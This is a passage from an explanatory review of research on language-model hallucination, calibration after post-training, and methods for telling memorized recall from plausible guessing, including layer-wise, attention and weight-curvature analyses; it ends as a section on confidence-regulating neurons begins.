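Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". They treat a model as a classifier that accepts a response if the model assigns it a probability above a threshold, and test this classifier on an equal mix of valid responses and random errors. The model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus miscalibration and a usually small correction. For an arbitrary fact that the model has not seen, the classifier can do little better than chance.

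The version that *Nature* published in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives this bound for arbitrary facts:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

The singleton rate is the share of the N training examples whose question is answered exactly once, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If the singleton rate is 0.20, the bound is about 0.18 minus miscalibration when N is 100 million, but only about 0.08 minus miscalibration when N is a million.

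### Evidence and objections

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship directly by training simple word-pair models on 10,000 film facts at a time and varying how often facts were repeated. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is consistent with a bound that subtracts it from the monofact rate. The exact relationship varied with the model and the data.

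They also found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples could reduce hallucination by up to 40%. They used the repetition to worsen calibration deliberately, by making models overconfident about those examples. Poor calibration is therefore not evidence that a model has stored little, since here it came from strengthening what the model had learned.

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is the easiest to challenge. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) show in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that under the original assumptions, a model could almost never produce a true statement absent from its training data. But science has structure that makes some unseen statements more plausible than others. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then tested them on results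 that postdate the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models trained on data with more monofacts produced more of those results. The models can't have memorized these results, so confidence in them has to come from learned structure.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove under the same assumption about unseen statements that a model that produces statements outside its training data will, with high probability, produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. Calibration matters in the original argument because it forces the model to produce unseen statements when many facts are missing. They also note that the original bound becomes useless for large enough training sets if unseen statements are not assumed to have equal expected probabilities.

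The bound doesn't explain every invented fact. Books and articles are usually mentioned in many places, so their monofact rate should be low, yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database would. They also argue that language models don't have to hallucinate. A system with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid errors by saying "I don't know" to everything else, but it would be a badly calibrated predictor of ordinary text.

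Calibration does carry some information about source when guesses are rarely right. A model that has learned nothing about someone's birthday will guess it only about once in 365 tries. If a calibrated model assigns 0.9 confidence to each of its answers about a thousand people's birthdays, about 900 are right, far more than guessing would produce. Unless the prompts revealed the dates, the model must have learned most of them. Calibration doesn't show whether it stored them as facts or as parts of memorized passages.

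### What post-training does

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the effect of post-training on six open models. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and calculated ECE from the probabilities of all four options. They tested each post-trained model both with plain text and with its chat template, the formatting that marks the user's and the assistant's turns.

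| Model | Base: accuracy | Base: ECE | Post-trained, plain text: ECE | Post-trained, chat template: accuracy | Post-trained, chat template: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 69.1% | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 79.3% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 73.0% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 83.2% | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 58.1% | 0.42 |
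| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 74.5% | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. On average, post-training added 0.131 to the ECE, and the chat template added another 0.027. The change ranged from 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.36 for Gemma 3 4B, so no single correction would work for all chat models.

In another experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with a proposed answer and measured the probability it gave to the answer being true. The answer appeared either in the user's message or as the model's own reply. On average, models gave the same answer a probability 0.158 higher when it appeared as their own. The facts stored in the weights were the same both times, so the difference came entirely from the conversation format.

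The training objective is part of the explanation. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and each answer is right that often. Sampling answers at those rates makes the model right 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time, while always giving the likelier answer makes it right 60% of the time. Training that rewards only correct answers therefore pushes the 0.6 towards 1, although accuracy can't rise above 60% without new knowledge.

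Nakkiran and colleagues found evidence for this explanation in three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses with log-loss were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further with Direct Preference Optimization, was much worse calibrated. This method uses a different objective, which teaches a model to favour the preferred of two responses. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in reasoning models, which become too confident in wrong answers when trained with rewards for checkable answers.

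Developers can partly restore calibration. Ma and colleagues trained for accuracy and calibration separately, and improved calibration without losing accuracy on mathematics and code. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes a method that reserves two special tokens and trains their relative probability to match the chance that an answer is right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) discusses a reward for writing an accurate confidence next to each answer. The last two methods calibrate a separate report about the answer, so the probabilities of the words in the answer itself may still be too high.

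### Reading confidence in a chat model

A probability of 0.99 from a chat model may reflect a memorized passage or a learned fact, or post-training may have raised it from 0.6. It is better to measure token confidence in the base model when it is available. Prompt wording also matters more in chat models. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive than the base version to paraphrases of the same question.

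A threshold for verbatim memorization that works for a base model may not work for its chat version. Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 0.8 to each token of a predictable 50-token passage, and post-training raises this to 0.9. The extraction probability rises from about 0.00001 to 0.005, which exceeds the 0.1% threshold used in the book study, although the model has memorized no more of the passage. Post-training can also hide memorization by lowering the probability of tokens that were not the model's top choice. Anyone who has only the chat model and its token probabilities needs to set the threshold on unseen text of the same kind, with the same chat template and temperature.

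## Can confidence separate a recalled fact from a plausible guess?

Token confidence separates a recalled fact from a weak guess fairly well, but it often fails when the guess rests on a strong association. A model can assign as much confidence to an answer it inferred from someone's name, or from two names that often appear together, as to a fact it has learned. Frequency in the training data doesn't separate them either, because it strengthens both recall and guesses. Changing the question and checking whether the answer changes with it gives better evidence.

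### Right answers without the fact

A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born, or because it has inferred the country from a Swedish-sounding name. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) calls such shortcuts heuristics and demonstrates them with invented subjects, about which a model can't have learned anything. GPT-2 XL predicted Japanese citizenship for "Hirashima Hideyoshi", presumably because of the name. It predicted that "Olre Hellspirit" came from "Hell", which repeats part of the prompt, and that "Balo Windhair" was a citizen of Canada, a default answer it tends to give whoever the subject is.

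The researchers detect each shortcut with a filter. For names, they ask the model in which country or city the name is common, and check whether the original answer is among its top ten predictions. For default answers, they replace the subject with "He", "She" or "It" and check the top ten predictions again. For repetition, they look for the answer in the subject's name.

Earlier research on how models store facts relied on 1,209 statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Saynova and colleagues found a possible shortcut in 510 of them. Eight of the statements contained the word "not", including "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of", which the model got credit for completing with "medicine".

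### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

To study these cases separately, Saynova and colleagues sorted predictions by GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models into four groups. For each type of fact, they took at least five wordings of the prompt from ParaRel, a collection of paraphrases. They used Wikipedia page views to estimate whether a model was likely to have learned about a subject.

| Group | Requirements | Example from GPT-2 XL |
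|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | Popular subject, correct answer in the top three for at least five wordings, no shortcut detected | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |
| Heuristics | Invented subject, same answer in the top three for at least five wordings, one shortcut detected | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" |
| Guesswork | Little-known subject, answer in the top three for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (correct answer: Berlin) |
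| Generic language modelling | Ordinary sentence that doesn't call for a fact | "Benjamin later joined a number of" → "other" |

In this study, a prediction is "confident" if it stays the same when the prompt is reworded, which is different from token confidence. Exact recall and heuristics are both confident by definition, and guesswork is not. The researchers don't report average probabilities for the groups, though they suggest that exact recall generally has higher probabilities. The experiment does show that stable answers don't require a stored fact, because GPT-2 XL produced 8,352 predictions that met the requirements for heuristics even though their subjects were invented.

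The filters also miss some shortcuts. GPT-2 XL made another 1,771 stable predictions about invented subjects that no filter flagged. For example, it connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. The exact-recall group therefore also requires a popular subject, but a model has learned the most associations for popular subjects.

The groups also differ inside the model. Exact recall depended most on middle layers at the last token of the subject, where earlier studies had located stored facts. Guesswork depended more on late layers at the end of the prompt, and heuristics did not depend on any single position. When the researchers cut the connection from the subject to the end of the prompt, the probability of the predicted token fell by up to 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesswork, but hardly at all for heuristics.

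### How frequency affects accuracy and confidence

Models recall facts more reliably if the facts appear often in their training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports this pattern in six saved versions of the open model OLMo. The pattern appears early in training and becomes stronger over time.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how well the references matched real publications. They fitted the scores with

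quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters in the model and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for the topic's frequency in the training data. The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. For 16 models from four families, model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation. In a linear version of the fit, a topic with ten times as many publications scored about 0.08 higher. S is a rough measure, though. A large topic also has more real papers, so a plausible invented paper may be more likely to resemble one of them.

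Confidence also rises with how often the subject and the answer appear together, even when the answer is wrong. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models to name film directors, song performers and the birthplaces of basketball players. They defined confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens, and counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the model's answer. Among wrong answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correlation between this count and confidence was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, after controlling for the popularity of the subject and the answer. For birthplaces it was only 0.04, perhaps because players and cities rarely appear in the same article. The correlation for films was no weaker in the larger of two Qwen2.5 models, at 0.20 with 7 billion parameters and 0.23 with 32 billion.

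### Why frequency doesn't prove recall

A model that always gives the same default answer will also seem to do better on frequent facts. For example, if 20 of 100 people were born in London and the other 80 in 80 different towns, a model that has learned nothing about any of them and always answers "London" will have 100% accuracy on the common birthplace and 0% on the rare ones.

The basketball answers partly fit this pattern. Only 13% of the cities in GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong answers were distinct, while 79% of the directors in its wrong answers about films were. The cities it named were also better known than the correct ones, with a median popularity score of 186 compared with 75. Across the three subjects, Ni and colleagues found that about 40% to 70% of its wrong answers were more popular than the right answer.

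Counting how often the subject and answer appear together reduces this problem, since most documents about London don't mention a given player. But two names can appear together for many reasons. Barack Obama built his political career in Chicago, so many documents mention both, and a model may name Chicago as his birthplace even though he was born in Honolulu. Some evidence also suggests that models represent the frequency of an answer more clearly than the frequency of a pairing. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) used measurements from inside models to predict both. The predictions were much better for the answer's frequency than for the pairing's, where they barely beat a simple baseline.

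### Distributional memorization

Distributional memorization is the correlation between a model's probabilities and frequencies in its training data. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Generalization v.s. Memorization* as a way to study whole abilities, such as translation, without retraining a model. Despite the name, it doesn't test whether a model can reproduce a passage.

They start by pairing phrases from a task's questions with phrases from its answers, and keep the pairs that a text-embedding model rates as similar in meaning. For trivia questions, they use the whole answer. They then search the training data for each pair and calculate

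P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents that contain both / occurrences of the question phrase

These estimates make up the task-gram model. The two phrases can be far apart in a document, so the estimates can capture links that counts of neighbouring words would miss. The researchers then multiply the language model's token confidences to get its probability for the same answer phrase. They rank all the pairs by each probability and calculate Spearman's correlation between the two rankings.

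Here are four invented trivia questions:

| Question | Occurrences of question phrase | Documents with both phrases | Task-gram probability (rank) | Model's probability (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.40 (1) | 0.70 (2) |
| B | 2,000 | 300 | 0.15 (2) | 0.80 (1) |
| C | 500 | 20 | 0.04 (3) | 0.10 (4) |
| D | 800 | 8 | 0.01 (4) | 0.20 (3) |

Each rank differs by 1, so the squared differences add up to 4. The correlation is 1 − 6 × 4 / (4 × 15), or 0.6. It depends only on the order, so the model's probabilities can be much higher than the task-gram probabilities without changing it.

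Wang and colleagues applied the measure to Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters:

| Task | Correlation, phrases of length three | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Above 0.35 | Correlation rises |
| Knowledge questions from MMLU | Above 0.25 | Correlation falls |
| Reasoning questions from MMLU | Lower than for knowledge questions | Correlation falls |
| Translation | Not significant | More phrase pairs that never occur together in the training data |
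| School mathematics | Not significant | Rankings disagree more |

On all four kinds of task, large enough models performed better when the training data contained more relevant phrase pairs. Relevant data can therefore help a model translate even if the model's probabilities don't follow the frequencies of particular phrases. The fall on MMLU's knowledge questions may occur because they ask about rarer facts than trivia questions do, so a larger model has to depart from raw frequencies to answer them.

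In a small follow-up, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions to look more or less like the training data. OLMo 7B answered 36.4% of the trivia questions correctly with the more familiar wording and 29.8% with the less familiar one. On mathematics, accuracy was slightly higher with the less familiar wording, at 3.1% compared with 2.5%. This fits the main result, but each figure comes from a single optimized prompt.

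A correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in ranks, so the model's probabilities depend mostly on other factors. The measure also doesn't separate recall from default answers. Its formula divides by the frequency of the question phrase but doesn't correct for the frequency of the answer. "London" would score well with many question phrases just because many documents mention it, and a model that often guesses "London" would produce a similar ranking.

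### Confident errors that follow familiar associations

A model can state a common fact when a rarer one is correct. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that the rate of such errors rises with the logarithm of how much more popular the dominant fact is. A model can make these errors even when it has learned the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), between 10% and 40% of errors made despite knowing the right answer exceeded the threshold for high certainty, and *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range of 9% to 43%.

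In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people and deliberately linked their surnames to attributes such as birth city. Each surname determined an attribute with probability ρ; otherwise, the attribute was chosen at random. They trained small models on half of these people, then used people the models had not seen to test methods of detecting false answers. Some methods worked well when ρ was 0, but most, including those based on token probabilities and entropy, failed when ρ was 0.9.

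When ρ is 0.9, guessing the surname's usual city is correct for about nine in ten strangers. As with the hockey players, most of whom are Canadian, even a well-calibrated guess doesn't show which people are the exceptions.

The same researchers found a similar pattern with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When the names in the question and the model's answer appeared together in more Wikipedia articles, the models were more confident and repeated the same answer more often. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, most detection methods did little better than chance on the questions where the names appeared together most often. The researchers also tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, but had to rely on the models' own confidence ratings and on repeated answers, so those results don't directly measure token confidence.

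In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of error in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They blocked the model's attention to the subject, and classed an error as associated with the subject if this changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers. Answer probability separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.86 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. For associated errors, the figures were 0.49 and 0.46, which is no better than guessing.

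Part of this failure may come from how the errors were chosen. A confident prediction can change more when the model loses access to the subject, so the test probably favours errors with high probabilities. Still, such errors are common enough to matter. They made up 16% of Llama's errors overall and about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects, which people are likely to ask about most.

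Frequency data can correct some of this overconfidence. Ni and colleagues added popularity and co-occurrence to the confidence estimate, which cut average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254 and expected calibration error from 0.356 to 0.050. However, Cheang and colleagues found that subject popularity alone detected associated errors only about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.48 for Llama and 0.52 for Mistral. A corrected score may also better predict whether an answer is right without showing whether the model recalled it.

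### Checks that change the question

Paraphrasing can show whether a model has learned a fact or only a particular wording. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) collected 2,150 hard-to-guess facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the passage that originally came before it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. They count it as known only if the model also answers four questions, two in each direction. For example, one direction asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and the other asks where Oasis played its first gig.

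GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, frontier models could not recall 25% to 33% of them across all four questions. A confident completion of the original passage is therefore weak evidence that a model can use the fact elsewhere. Frontier models encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower.

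Models rarely passed this test by lucky guessing. In fewer than 0.5% of cases, a model answered all four questions without reasoning after failing to supply the fact in its original context. The figure would probably be higher for questions like Astrid Lindgren's country of birth, because guessable facts had been removed beforehand.

An answer can persist across paraphrases without being a recalled fact. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reworded each question 30 times and varied the instructions and sampling settings. Some confident errors became correct answers in at least one version, but others persisted in all of them. About ten rewordings were enough to classify most errors the same way as all 30.

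Ten rewordings can still fail to elicit a fact that the model has learned. When rewording did produce the right answer, typically only 17% of the versions worked for Gemma and 13% for Llama. If each rewording has an independent 17% chance of success, all ten will fail about 16% of the time.

Swapping the name in a prompt tests whether a model's answer depends on the particular person or only on the kind of name they have. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) compared the names of 995 public figures with control names that shared the figure's first name or surname, differed from the full name by a single edit, or were unrelated but matched for region and gender. They put each name into a short text that didn't mention an occupation, then asked three commercial models to label the person's occupation using only the text.

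GPT-5.6 Luna gave a famous person's real occupation 17 percentage points more often when the text used that person's name than when it used an unrelated name. The effect appeared only for figures the model recognized, which is good evidence that it came from knowledge of those people rather than from their names alone. Replacing the name with a placeholder removed the effect. When the text stated a different occupation, none of the three models used the remembered one. The experiment measured labels, but researchers could use the same control names to compare token probabilities.

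Cue removal tests whether a model can predict the answer from the rest of the prompt. Saynova and colleagues scrambled the model's representation of the subject in the 1,209 statements from earlier research. In 22 cases the original answer became more likely, and in another 37 its probability fell by less than 40%. One of these prompts ended with "professionally plays the sport of ice", which makes "hockey" likely for any athlete.

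### Checking one fact

Astrid Lindgren was born in Vimmerby, a small town in Sweden, and died in Stockholm. Of three hypothetical models, one has learned her birthplace, another infers her country from her name, and the third associates her with Vimmerby without having learned why. The example uses "Astrid Lindqvist" as a similar name with no famous owner, and all the probabilities are invented.

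| Prompt | Answer measured | Learned birthplace | Name only | Association only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrid Lindgren was born in | Sweden | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Astrid Lindgren is originally from | Sweden | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| She was born in | Sweden | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Astrid Lindqvist was born in | Sweden | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The author of *Pippi Longstocking* was born in | Sweden | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
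| Astrid Lindgren was born in the town of | Vimmerby | 0.85 | 0.001 | 0.80 |
| Astrid Lindqvist was born in the town of | Vimmerby | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Astrid Lindgren died in the city of | Vimmerby | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.75 |

The first two prompts can't distinguish the models, because all three give "Sweden" a high probability on both. "Sweden" is unlikely after "She was born in", so it isn't a default answer. But replacing "Astrid Lindgren" with "Astrid Lindqvist" barely changes the result, even in the model that has learned the fact. The name alone is enough to predict the country, so high confidence in "Sweden" is weak evidence of recall.

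Replacing the name with "The author of *Pippi Longstocking*" removes that cue and exposes the second model. But the new wording may add another cue if a model has learned that the book is Swedish. A model that knows Lindgren's birthplace could also fail this prompt because it can't identify her as the book's author.

Asking for the town is a stronger test, since a Swedish name makes Vimmerby only slightly more likely than any other small Swedish town. The first and third models both pass, and the control name confirms that their answers depend on Lindgren herself. Only the question about where she died separates them, because the third model wrongly answers Vimmerby again.

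The first model's answers could still come from a memorized sentence about Lindgren's birth. To test this, a researcher could ask for the town in several new wordings and reverse the question by asking which children's author was born in Vimmerby. If the model's confidence is high only after the words of a known training passage, it has probably stored the wording without learning a fact it can use elsewhere.

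## Do signals inside the model separate recall from prediction?

Signals inside a model separate some kinds of recall from some kinds of prediction, but there is little evidence that they do so when confidence is equal. Most experiments compare memorized text with unmemorized text that the model predicts less confidently, so an internal difference may only reflect the difference in confidence. The experiments discussed here also used fairly small models, with at most 12 billion parameters.

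In the Velmora sentence, "green" and "Australia" both had a probability of 0.98, although the model had memorized one from the page and could have predicted the other from a learned fact. A useful internal signal must differ between two such tokens. Researchers have looked for one in activations, attention and weights. Activations are the numbers a model computes for each token in each layer. Within a layer, several attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine these computations.

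### How a prediction forms layer by layer

A model normally converts activations into token probabilities only after its last layer. Researchers can apply the same conversion after an earlier layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) used this method to compare memorized idioms with other text.

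The researchers wanted idioms that a model could complete only from memory, so they set two criteria. The last word had to be the only correct one in any context, and predicting it had to require the entire prompt. "Crying over spilt" qualifies, since a model relying on meaning alone might predict "wine" or "water" instead of "milk". "It's raining cats and" fails the second criterion because "cats" alone suggests "dogs". The researchers removed idioms of fewer than four words, idioms whose last word was close in meaning to an earlier one, and idioms that at least three of four test models could complete from a fragment. This left 814 idioms.

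GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) completed 364 of the idioms correctly, and the researchers counted these as memorized. They compared the memorized idioms with the 450 that the model got wrong and with short extracts from Wikipedia.

Predictions for memorized idioms formed in two steps. In the early layers, the predicted word climbed from a rank in the thousands to near the top of the vocabulary, while its probability stayed close to zero. In the later layers, its probability rose steeply. In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, the first step lasted until about layer 20, when the probability was still below 0.1. The steps were much less distinct for the comparison text.

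Haviv and colleagues tested what the layers contribute by disabling parts of the feed-forward networks in up to three neighbouring layers at a time. Disabling them in early layers often changed the predicted word, while disabling them in upper layers rarely changed it but could lower its probability by up to 33%.

Memorized idioms were more predictable than the comparison text, with an average final probability above 0.6 compared with about 0.2. A word that ends at 0.6 has to gain that probability in some layer, so the higher final probability partly explains the steeper rise. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell memorized idioms from the others, which shows how much the earlier layers add. Guessing would score 50%.

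| Information given to the classifier | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | BERT Base | BERT Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final probability only | 79.5% | 83.3% | 77.7% | 74.2% |
| Probability at every layer | 84.6% | 84.0% | 84.2% | 77.6% |

The earlier layers improved accuracy by between 0.7 and 6.5 percentage points. Most of the usable information was already in the final confidence.

A test on facts comes closer to a comparison at equal confidence. For 786 factual statements that GPT-2 Medium completed correctly, the average probability reached 0.62 and then fell to 0.21 in the last two layers, about the same as for the Wikipedia extracts. The facts still showed the two steps that were missing from the extracts. This suggests that probability can change differently across the layers even when the final confidence is similar, although similar averages can hide large differences between individual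 tokens. Some of the correct completions may also have come from shortcuts of the kind Saynova and colleagues found, despite a filter to remove easily guessed facts.

### Locating memorized paragraphs

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights a model uses to reproduce longer passages. They studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model trained on The Pile. Given a 50-token prefix, the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 paragraphs. They compared these with 12,422 paragraphs for which it got at most the first 10 tokens right.

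The researchers measured gradients, which show how much a small change to each weight would affect the log-loss on a text. According to the paper's abstract and main text, gradients in the lower layers were larger for memorized paragraphs than for non-memorized ones, but a figure caption describes the opposite pattern.

They then calculated which weights would have to change to make the model forget a memorized paragraph while keeping its predictions on other paragraphs the same. One attention head in a low layer stood out, and it attended mainly to rare words such as "Washington" and "Subscribe". Distinctive words also mattered when the researchers replaced single tokens in the prefix with random ones. In one paragraph, replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the suffix, reduced the number of correct tokens from 50 to 5. On average, though, memorized continuations were harder to disrupt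 than others.

To check that they had found the right weights, Stoehr and colleagues retrained only the 0.1% with the largest gradients. This removed more of the memorized text than retraining every weight did, with less damage to other paragraphs. Retraining a random 0.1% did not work. The selected weights therefore matter for reproducing these paragraphs, but they may matter just as much for any predictable text. The experiment can't rule this out because the model assigned lower probabilities to the comparison paragraphs.

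### Guessed and recalled text

Later work suggests that Stoehr and colleagues' findings partly reflected predictability. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) found that 54% of the samples in the Stoehr dataset were computer code, whose strict syntax makes much of it predictable.

They studied 64-token samples from The Pile, using Pythia models. In many of these, the model reproduces the last 32 tokens exactly when given the first 32. The researchers divided these extractable samples into two classes:

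- **Guessed:** the sample follows a counting or repeating template, or its prefix and suffix share about half their wording.
- **Recalled:** every other sample that the model reproduces exactly.

Samples that the model did not reproduce formed a third class.

The researchers then represented the attention in each layer as a grid, where each cell shows how strongly one token attends to an earlier one. Repeated text produces diagonal lines in the grid. The researchers trained small image-recognition networks to sort the grids into the three classes, reasoning that the networks would succeed only if the model used attention differently across the classes.

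Dentan and colleagues report that the networks classified 89.9% of the test samples correctly, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. The networks misclassified 6.5% of guessed samples as recalled and 6.9% of recalled samples as guessed. The researchers describe the guessed share of extractable samples as "a significant proportion" but give no percentage in the text. Readers can't calculate it from the test results either, because the researchers used equal numbers of samples from each class.

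An older classification by Prashanth and colleagues worked less well. It separates passages with more than five copies in the training data from passages with fewer. The networks recognized only two-thirds of the samples that had few copies and followed no template. Dentan and colleagues conclude that extra copies make memorization more likely but don't change how attention works when the model reproduces a passage.

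The networks also relied on different layers for different classes. In Pythia 12B, they identified guessed samples mainly from lower layers, with a peak at layer 6 of 36, where the diagonal lines showed links between the prefix and the suffix. They identified recalled samples mostly from the last few layers, where each token attended to the few tokens just before it. The low-layer head that Stoehr and colleagues found may therefore have more to do with repetition and syntax than with stored paragraphs. The finding that models recall idioms in early layers could still be right, because that experiment disabled feed-forward networks, which Dentan and colleagues did not examine.

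This comparison is fairer than the earlier ones because the model reproduces both the guessed and the recalled text word for word. However, the model's confidence may still differ between the two, and greedy decoding hides any such difference.

A bigger problem is that the labels come from the overlap between prefix and suffix, which can be calculated from the text alone. The result shows that attention patterns reflect repetition in the text. It doesn't show that the model memorized everything in the recalled class, which could also include stock phrases and other text that is easy to predict without repetition. The rules would also class a software licence that repeats its own wording as guessed, even if the model had memorized it.

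*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) raises a related doubt about the extractable samples. It studies Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and questions whether exact reproduction of 32 tokens is a robust definition of verbatim memorization.

### Weights that few texts use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to use loss curvature to separate memorization from more general abilities in the weights. Curvature is high in a particular direction if moving the weights slightly that way from their trained values raises the log-loss a lot.

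Some directions in the weights have very high curvature on a single memorized text but low curvature when averaged over many texts. Suppose one direction helps with all 100 texts in a set and has a curvature of 4 on each, so its average is 4. Another direction supports one memorized passage and has a curvature of 100 on that passage but 0 on the other 99 texts, so its average is only 1. Weights that serve individual passages should therefore be among those with low average curvature.

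The researchers estimated curvature from about 20 million tokens of text. For each weight matrix W, they measured how the activations entering it vary together and how the gradients on its output side vary together. This lets them split the matrix into components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ, where component ij has a curvature of about λᵢ × μⱼ

Here vⱼ is a direction in the input, uᵢ is a direction in the output, and Cᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between them. μⱼ measures how much the activations vary along vⱼ, and λᵢ measures how much the gradients vary along uᵢ. The edit keeps components in order of curvature, highest first, until they make up 60% of the total, and sets the rest to zero. Merullo and colleagues applied it to feed-forward matrices in three layers of OLMo 2 7B. The method needs a list of memorized passages only to choose which layers to edit.

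Memorized and ordinary text already differed before the edit. In one layer, memorized text activated the lowest-curvature half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the highest-curvature tenth 26% more strongly.

The edit affected abilities very unevenly:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
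| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Factual questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The curvature edit reduced exact recitation from 99.9% to 3.4% for passages from the training data and to 16.1% for historical quotations. A competing method, which learns from a list of memorized passages, reduced these rates to 6.0% and 60.0%, so it was much less effective on text it had not been trained to remove. The curvature edit also raised the average log-loss on general text by about 0.26 bits per token.

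In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy also fell by as much as 78% on the rarest kinds of fact, such as the chief executive of a company, but barely changed on the most common kinds.

The results for factual questions are good evidence that the edit damages recall more than it damages the model's ability to use information in the prompt. The evidence on recitation is harder to interpret because memorized passages were compared with ordinary text, which the model presumably found harder to predict. A better control would be a numbered list that the model had never seen but could continue as confidently as the memorized passages.

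Recitation is also a stricter test than answering a question, because a passage from the training data counts only if all 48 tokens of the suffix are correct. If each token independently had a 93% chance of staying correct after the edit, only about 3% of the passages would remain fully correct. For the quotations, which have eight-token suffixes, a rate of 16.1% corresponds to about 80% per token. This is similar to factual questions, where the model kept 74–86% of its accuracy. The comparison is rough, since one wrong token can cause others, but it suggests that much of the gap between recitation and factual recall comes from the length of the passages.

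The drop in arithmetic shows that low curvature is not specific to memorized text. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized arithmetic problems, or that precise calculation may depend on weights that few other tasks use. Either way, curvature seems to measure how widely the model uses a direction, which only partly overlaps with memorization. They tested only two language models, the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2.

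### Neurons that adjust confidence

Some parts of a model change its confidence without changing which token it prefers. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies entropy neurons, units in the last feed-forward network that spread out or concentrate the model's predictions.

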